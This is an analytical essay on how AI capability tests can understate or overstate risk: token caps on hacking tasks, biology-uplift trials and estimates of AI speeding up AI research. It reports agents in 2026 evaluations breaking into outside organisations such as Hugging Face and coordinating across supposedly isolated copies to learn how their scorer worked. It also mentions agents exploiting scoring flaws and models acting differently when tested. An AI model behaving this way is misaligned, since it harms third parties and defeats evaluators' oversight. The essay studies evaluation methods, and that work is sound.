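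In some tests, larger token budgets barely raised scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made little difference on two hacking benchmarks. On one of them, a model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed tasks, and it still failed nearly all of those tasks with twice the budget. So hitting the limit isn't, by itself, evidence that the limit prevented a success, because the model may have made no progress over the last million tokens. AISI, which did find gains from larger budgets, says that many older models levelled off quickly and that this began to change for hacking tasks in November 2025, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. A single doubling is also a weak test, since AISI's gains came from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

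Extra spending may affect defensive work differently from attack. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models' success on an offensive benchmark rose with spending. On a benchmark where the model investigates an intrusion, the best scorer used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would have stopped improving with more spending. But it suggests that in an investigation, finding the right evidence matters more than persistence.

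AISI's proposed explanation for the whole pattern is that extra tokens help most where the model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. For example, a model can test code by running it, but it can't test medical advice on a patient. The results of cyberattacks are mostly easy to check, which is a reason to expect capped scores to understate what a model can do there.

### The longest task a cap can cover

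It is possible to estimate how long a task has to be before a given cap makes it impossible. The AI Security Institute took 78 of its hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the time each would take a skilled human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The two rise together according to a power law,

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $t$ is the human's time, $C$ is the number of tokens, and $C_0$ is the number needed for some reference task of length $t_0$. The exponent $\alpha$ was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. For a budget of $B$ tokens, the longest task within reach is then

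$$t_{\max} = t_0\left(\frac{B}{C_0}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The Last Ones, which takes a human 20 hours and a model 30 million tokens, can serve as the reference task. AISI's earlier work often capped models at 2.5 million tokens. That cap covers tasks that take a human up to 1 hour 40 minutes if $\alpha$ is 1, but only about 35 minutes if $\alpha$ is 0.7. Under it, a model that could do a full day's hacking would score as if it could do only an hour's. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens raises the limit to between 33 and 41 hours.

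AISI's measurements fit the first of these figures better than the second. It estimates that the best current models complete hacking tasks up to about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and up to about 14 hours long with 50 million. The token cap therefore explains most of the limit at the small budget, but at the large one the models fall well short of what the cap would allow, so a real gap in skill or another restriction in the test is also limiting them. The formula's hours are rough because it rests on one simulated network, which differs from the puzzles in the suite. But the sevenfold rise is measured, and the larger budget also makes AISI's trend for the past year about 60% steeper.

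The power law is approximate. AISI illustrates it by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are best read as loose orders of magnitude, because with an exponent of 1, going from a minute to an hour would multiply the tokens by 60, not by roughly 1,000. The link between human effort and tokens is weaker in other data. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings for 500 software repairs with the tokens models used, and found only a modest correlation. About 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

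*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on ordinary computer use, such as working through websites and office programs. The agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, as the law would predict. But 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents, largely because the agents struggled to read and operate the screen, and extra tokens may not fix that problem.

Newer models can also do more within the same token cap. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite with just 2.5 million tokens each. Scores can also understate ability when a model solves almost everything, because the test can't show how much more it could do, however large the token budget. Testers call this saturation, and they can fix it only by writing harder tasks.

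AISI reports such results carefully. It wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in its suite. Without those conditions, the 16-minute figure would seem to depend only on the model.

### When no successes means little

A generous budget doesn't help much if the tester makes only a few attempts. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. The highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the rate at which ten straight failures would happen one time in twenty. For $n$ attempts it is

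$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which for ten attempts gives 26%. For the five attempts per task that McFadyen and colleagues made under each condition, it is 45%. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 failures in a row. At AISI's average cost of about $10 for a run with 50 million tokens, that would be some $3,000 for one puzzle and over $200,000 for all 71.

Small samples add noise to scores but don't bias them downward. When successes are rare, however, most testers who make only a few attempts will see none, and they may be tempted to report that the model can't do the task. If a model's true success rate is 2%, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and the early failures don't alert anyone.

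Averages over a benchmark are steadier than scores on single tasks, because the errors on a hundred tasks partly cancel. But ruling out a dangerous capability usually depends on the hardest tasks, and each of those gets only a few attempts. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts succeed, to exclude flukes. With five attempts, a task the model solves one time in five would meet that standard only about a quarter of the time, so the rule would be a poor one for ruling out a danger, though it makes sense for comparing models.

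In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two early methods for estimating how often a model succeeds at a task it rarely completes, without hundreds of runs. In the milestone method, testers split the task into stages, measure the model's success rate at each stage and multiply the rates together. If a model passes each of three stages 20% of the time, its estimated chance of finishing is 0.8%, which is too low to measure directly with a few dozen runs. In expert best-of-N, a human expert picks the best of several actions the model proposes, and testers reduce the estimated success rate to allow for the help.

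*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods against directly measured success rates. Both gave steadier estimates than simple counting, but both were biased. The milestone method's estimates were too low on many realistic tasks because of its restrictive assumptions. For example, a model may reach the goal by a route that skips a milestone, and multiplying the stages' success rates gives it no credit for that. Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low on every task tested, and by a wider margin, which the paper attributes to how the method discounts the expert's help. Suppose the expert chooses among ten actions at each of three points. If only the chosen action would have worked each time, the model alone had one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If half of the ten would have worked, it had one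 chance in eight.

So the methods designed to catch rare dangerous successes also produced estimates that were too low. Højmark and colleagues recommended better statistical estimators from the existing literature.

### Errors in the other direction

A high score still can't be taken at face value. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it. Some of these inflate scores directly, as when developers can run a test as often as they like or build its answer key into the system they are testing. All 26 benchmarks had at least one significant weakness. The paper's ratings are expert judgements of how badly a benchmark could mislead a reader, so they don't show how many points to subtract from a score.

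Leaks may have affected AISI's budget study too. McFadyen and colleagues used the public FrontierMath problems and caution that newer models may have been trained on them. If so, some of the newer models' advantage at large budgets comes from memorization. Kapoor and colleagues also found, in their survey of long, realistic trials, that agents working entirely on their own often exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

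The study also contains two examples of faulty grading. A small language model marked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark a sample, and treated the verdicts they agreed on as correct. The small model had passed 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers and failed 22 of 184 correct ones, so its marking made scores slightly too low.

On HealthBench the small model's grading errors were much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and it overrated answers as often as it underrated them. Such errors cancel in an average over many answers, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, but not when the study keeps the best of several answers, because the grader is likely to have overrated the one it marked highest. If ten answers were equally good and the errors independent, the highest mark would be about 0.37 too high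 on average. The errors cluster by question, which makes the effect smaller, but the large gain on HealthBench from ten separate attempts could still be partly due to grading errors.

The most serious doubt about hacking tests concerns the simulated networks, which in AISI's case no one defends. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that AISI itself says it can't tell how the models' abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. In a real company, software may raise an alarm and staff may cut off the intruder, so an attack that takes 100 million tokens of trial and error has many chances to fail. A larger token budget gives a better estimate of what the model can do in the simulation, but it may also widen the gap between the simulation and a real attack, since defenders are most likely to notice slow, noisy attempts.

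Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which could move a score in either direction.

### What the 2026 intrusions add

In unplanned incidents in 2026, models broke into real organisations while being tested. METR's independent investigation, published in August, describes how OpenAI agents in a July hacking evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that had been set up wrongly.

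After July 2026 it was clear from these incidents that models could sometimes get into a real organisation's systems without anyone having told them to. Early that year, a sceptic could still reasonably have said that success against an undefended simulated network proved nothing about live companies. Anyone who had used a test result to rule out such break-ins by the same models would now be proved wrong.

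We can't calculate a success rate from these attacks. The 700 agents worked together on one target, so they count as one successful attack, not 700. The organisations aren't a representative sample, because an agent looking for a way in tends to find the weakest system it can reach. The number of attempts is also unclear. Most tests keep the model away from real networks, so the runs in which nothing happened can't all be counted as failed break-ins. The true rate per serious attempt could be high or low. For one-off successes in general, Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting the success rate per dollar spent, where feasible.

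METR thought the agents being evaluated attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A high score from agents that had learned this could overstate their skill at the set tasks, even though breaking into a company to learn it took considerable skill of the kind the evaluation was meant to measure.

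## Whether biology test scores predict success in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are expensive, so researchers who wanted to know whether models could help people make biological weapons first asked people to write plans.

### The plan-writing studies of January 2024

Two controlled studies came out that month, one from the American policy institute RAND and one from OpenAI. In the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically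 significant. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

The study could have detected only a large effect, because it had just 36 participants and they worked in teams, which left far fewer than 36 plans to compare. A forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, cites RAND's own warning that the method was sensitive to who was in each team, so one unusually able member could matter more than the model. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

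OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of GPT-4. According to The Decoder, the participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 undergraduates who had taken at least one biology course. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

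A rough formula shows how big an effect such a study can find. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that researchers would detect 80% of the time is about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. If OpenAI split its 50 biologists evenly, $n$ was 25 and $d$ was about 0.8. Suppose the biologists' marks had a standard deviation of 2 points. A true gain of one point would then have gone undetected more often than not.

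So these studies made a very large benefit from early models unlikely, but neither could rule out a moderate one.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

In April 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Many questions include an image, and the question writers looked for practical knowledge that a web search wouldn't turn up. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues write that the leading model beat 94% of the virologists, well before many forecasters had expected models to reach that level.

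The virologists' score of 22.1% is better than it sounds. In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% of the time with 10. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. After a failed experiment, a virologist would normally talk to colleagues or repeat the experiment with something changed. The test therefore compares the model with experts working without some of their usual ways of solving problems.

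Ho and Berg still considered the VCT more informative about biological risk than the other two public tests that developers used most. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy reminded them of a science quiz. LAB-Bench includes questions where the model must find an error that the test's writers planted in a published procedure, and they pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. By June 2025, models had largely saturated both tests but not the VCT.

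They were more impressed by a high score on the VCT than on the other tests, because the VCT is so difficult and draws on tacit knowledge. But they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test.

### Novices with a model at a desk

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

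On the VCT, novices with the internet scored 5.1%, close to what guessing would give on the shorter questions. Novices with models scored 27.7%, above the virologists' average. They beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, though they had much longer to answer.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval they give is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If novices without a model are right 5% of the time, multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives

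$$p = \frac{4.16 \times 0.05/0.95}{1 + 4.16 \times 0.05/0.95} \approx 0.18$$

Accuracy therefore rises about 3.6-fold, in line with the paper's adjusted figures, which go from roughly 5% to "over 17%". That is a big improvement, but novices with models are still wrong more than four times out of five.

The sample of novices was also small. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, alternating between working with models and without. Their results are weak evidence about novices in general, however many questions they answered. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each. Some participants had tested language models before.

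The models alone sometimes scored far higher than the novices they were helping. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices must have either failed to get good answers from the models or rejected the good answers they got. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

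The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions. But a few participants had found the exam's questions online, which makes the result hard to trust.

The models gave novices no advantage on one task set, a long virology design exercise. Novices with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the published paper the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for information. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the scores. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the effect of providing the paper, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a novice who already had that source would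 gain less.

Novices with models were also badly overconfident, averaging about 45% accuracy when they reported being 100% sure. A confident mistake loses a mark on a written test but can waste several days' work in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

The first of two laboratory studies was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common, harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of its users would still occur by chance about one time in four.

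After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with the model and three of five with only the internet. However, the paper describes only one extra success in the internet group, which would bring its total to two, not three. Staff had given hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably raised both totals.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to tell the groups apart. They argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people, since people vary too much for a small trial to reach statistical significance. Their pilot produced some observations of this kind. An earlier version of the model, which could speak and see, kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Users of o1 complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. The pilot had ten participants, which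 is enough to reveal such problems but far too few to estimate the size of any uplift.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. The first group, of 77 people, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

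The main outcome was whether people completed three tasks, which used harmless materials and together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table shows the results for those three tasks and two others.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
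| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The core tasks are growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit is for growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that is statistically significant on its own. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing five tasks, and chance would produce a result that strong on at least one of them about one time in nine. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts,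 so a real benefit on this task seems likely.

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The steps are cumulative, so these leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives no further help. Using a statistical model of people's progress, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

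Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance, although it uses much more of the data.

Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would wrongly suggest that AI makes someone nearly three times as likely to complete all three, because it assumes that success on one task is unrelated to success on the others. Some people could evidently do most of the work, while many could do little of it. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also assembled DNA. Only one or two would have done so if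 they had been no better at it than the rest of their group.

### What the trial could have detected

Based on pilot runs, Active Site had expected many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

Because the internet group's completion rate was only 6.6%, the trial was much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

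Five people finished in the internet group, so the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 had finished in the AI group. Tripling the odds of finishing would produce 13 or 14 on average, so even an effect that large could easily have produced a non-significant result.

Hong and colleagues also report a survey in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, forecast completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The respondents clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, since the observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. But their forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25. That ratio is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results don't establish that the respondents overestimated how much AI would help.

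The same caution applies when comparing this trial with the desk study. The desk study's interval starts at 2.63 and the trial's, for a typical laboratory task, ends at 2.62, but they can't be compared directly because the first is for odds ratios and the second for ratios of success rates. If 18% of novices succeed at a task unaided, a 2.62-fold increase in the success rate is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 4, which is well inside the desk study's interval. The central estimates are far apart, so the laboratory gain was probably smaller, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight difference to a very large one.

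The desk result would therefore probably have overestimated laboratory uplift in mid-2025, but treating the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help at all could lead to an estimate that is too low.

### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

Before the trial, sceptics argued that novices would lack the manual skill to use a model's advice. One finding that supports them is that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show hand movements that are hard to put into words.

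The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells requires careful sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, yet more than half the internet group managed it, and AI's help was clearest on this task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty came before the hands-on work. Participants had to work out from the genetic sequences which materials they needed, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones.

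Active Site had planned for the opposite pattern, assuming that AI would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5% for assembling DNA but only from 53% to 58% for growing cells. The models' test scores were little help in predicting the actual results. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on a DNA-assembly benchmark from LAB-Bench, a collection that Ho and Berg considered largely saturated. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but in the laboratory the model had to produce the answer itself, often in response to an incomplete question from someone who couldn't tell whether the reply was wrong.

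Poor use of the models probably accounts for some of the gap. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or the equipment might have helped a model identify a problem. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, less than the 2.5 million that AISI often allowed for a single hacking puzzle. The comparison is loose, because a conversation needs far fewer tokens than an agent working by itself, but it suggests that participants came nowhere near the models' limits. Novices in the desk study also seem to have used the models poorly, since they often did worse than the models themselves.

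However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The uncertainty is wide enough that heavy use could still be a considerable advantage. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit, and token counts don't measure how good the questions are.

Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the tasks outside it, while a real attacker could work for months. With more time, some of the AI group might have finished, and the group's lead at intermediate steps suggests that a longer trial might have shown more benefit from AI. But extra time would help the internet group too. At Los Alamos, a second attempt narrowed the gap between the groups or left it unchanged, depending on which of the paper's two totals for the internet group is right.

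The age of the models can't explain much of the difference between the desk study and the trial, because both used models of roughly the same generation. Their age matters more when applying the trial's results to the models of late 2026. Participants got GPT-5 only in the fifth week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final days. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since then make far fewer errors with genetic sequences. Because such errors accounted for much of what went wrong in assembling DNA, this improvement alone could let newer models give novices much more help with that task.

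The participants' inexperience may also have limited the effect. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though neither gain was conclusive. Anthropic has reported a clearer benefit from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 on a written planning task with its help and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable.

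In the trial, prior biology experience did not noticeably change how much AI helped, but participants had little experience to compare. General ability seems to have mattered about as much as AI. People's odds of successfully growing cells rose by a factor of 1.9 for each standard deviation they scored higher on a reasoning test, and by a factor of about 1.8 if they had AI. A trial of ordinary beginners may therefore provide little evidence about what the most capable beginner, or a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, could do with a model.

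The trial also left out parts of a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous procedure. This probably made success easier for both groups, so the completion rates would overstate how often a novice could do the whole job from scratch. The effect on uplift is less clear, because a model might help greatly in planning how to obtain equipment or be no use to someone who can't pay for it.

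To find out whether a higher test score leads to more success in the laboratory, researchers would need to compare how well people do the same practical tasks with help from models that have different scores. Active Site's trial could not do this because participants were free to switch between models. Until someone does, a rise in a model's VCT score is evidence that the model knows more about virology, but it can't be used to calculate how many more novices could do the work.

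## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI's effect on AI research is easier to study than most of the feared harms in biology, which researchers can only simulate. It is already happening inside AI companies and leaves records, such as the scores of successive models, computing budgets and code. Until late 2026, outsiders saw few of these records and relied mostly on surveys and short tests. Then METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing internal data at Anthropic. Its assessment is still an estimate, but it is a better check on earlier estimates than outsiders had before.

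The quantity in dispute is a ratio between two rates of progress. We can divide the pace at which a company's models improve today by the pace in some earlier period, or by the pace the company would manage today if its researchers had no AI to help them:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{now}}}{r_{\text{before}}} \qquad a = \frac{r_{\text{now}}}{r_{\text{without AI}}}$$

Anyone with the scores of old and new models can estimate $g$, but estimating $a$ always involves judgement because the company can't be observed working without AI. The two ratios are equal only if nothing besides AI changed the company's pace. For example, a company that hired twice as many researchers might double $g$ even if AI didn't help at all.

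Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company judges itself against a twofold speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats this as an early-warning threshold, so it can be useful even if nothing dangerous happens at exactly that speed. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up its own development. At twice the old pace, a safeguard that takes a year to build must work on models that would previously have been two years away. Better models may also speed up the research that produces the next ones.

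### Faster people, more code and faster progress

An engineer can work faster without the company's models improving any faster, and engineers can be poor judges of their own speed. METR demonstrated the second problem in a 2025 randomised trial. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), 16 experienced developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the Cursor Pro code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

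The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

If Anthropic's staff misjudged themselves as much as the developers in the study did, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third. But the staff's error may be different. The developers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add, and they used far weaker models than those of 2026. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that it couldn't yet explain the gap between perception and measurement, and that time saved is only one aspect of productivity.

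METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented new data on how much AI speeds up software developers. Trials of this kind become harder to interpret as developers come to depend on AI. Developers who would hate to work without it may refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks where it helps them most. The trial then covers the people and tasks that AI helps least, so it underestimates the speedup. It is also unclear how many hours to count toward each task when developers run several AI agents at once.

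Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impressions, but it creates a different problem. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A simple formula shows why. If coding takes up a share $s$ of someone's work, AI makes it $k$ times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

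$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding is a third of the work and $k$ is 8, the overall speed-up is 1.4. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.5, because the other two-thirds of the work would remain.

That formula assumes that more code can't replace other work. But a researcher who can quickly build ten versions of an experiment may spend less time deciding which one to build. If code and other work can replace each other to the degree that economists' standard Cobb-Douglas formula assumes, eight times as much code doubles total output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. METR's note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* also treats the eightfold figure as compatible with more than a doubling. The code count is therefore consistent with anything from a modest gain to one above Anthropic's threshold.

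Even a real doubling of researchers' productivity might not double the company's progress, because experiments need computing power and faster researchers may spend more time waiting for it. The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to progress for similar reasons. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index on which Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction, with human oversight. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that work did not limit the company's progress, handing it to Claude would barely change the pace of research.

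### The staff survey and METR's May review

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report drew substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

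METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when there are few answers.

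METR also objected that Anthropic's report concentrated on whether a model could automate research, and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job. This objection gained support later, when METR worked inside the company and staff told it that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing less.

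METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own evaluations suggested the model couldn't do the research in key fields by itself, and there were no public reports of it automating any of those fields after its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report, whose conclusion rested on a weak survey.

Surveys have continued to produce large estimates. A comment in *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, in which heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x, which suggests that a few people reported very large gains. wunan didn't believe the figures, partly because of METR's trial. By autumn 2026 the estimates were higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says, based on informal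 polls and interviews, that staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

If staff really were 12 times as productive, something else must have been holding the company back, because METR estimated its overall pace at only about twice the old one. More likely, part of the twelvefold gain is real but doesn't affect the company's pace, and part is overestimation. We can't tell from the surveys how large each part is. The doubling in reported productivity since the summer is somewhat better evidence than the twelvefold figure, because if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, the exaggeration would cancel out. But enthusiasm for a new model might change how much they exaggerate.

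### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published another Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is a claim about $a$, and Anthropic had become less confident in it because its most concrete tests were approaching saturation. Outside testers have the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

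METR was also allowed to read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

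The public wording was arithmetically defensible because the central estimate was just below two, but it gave readers the impression of a safe margin when the private estimate had almost none. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold.

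Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That minimum doesn't exclude a twofold speed-up, so it gives little indication of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of about 1.7 times.

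### How METR arrived at 1.9

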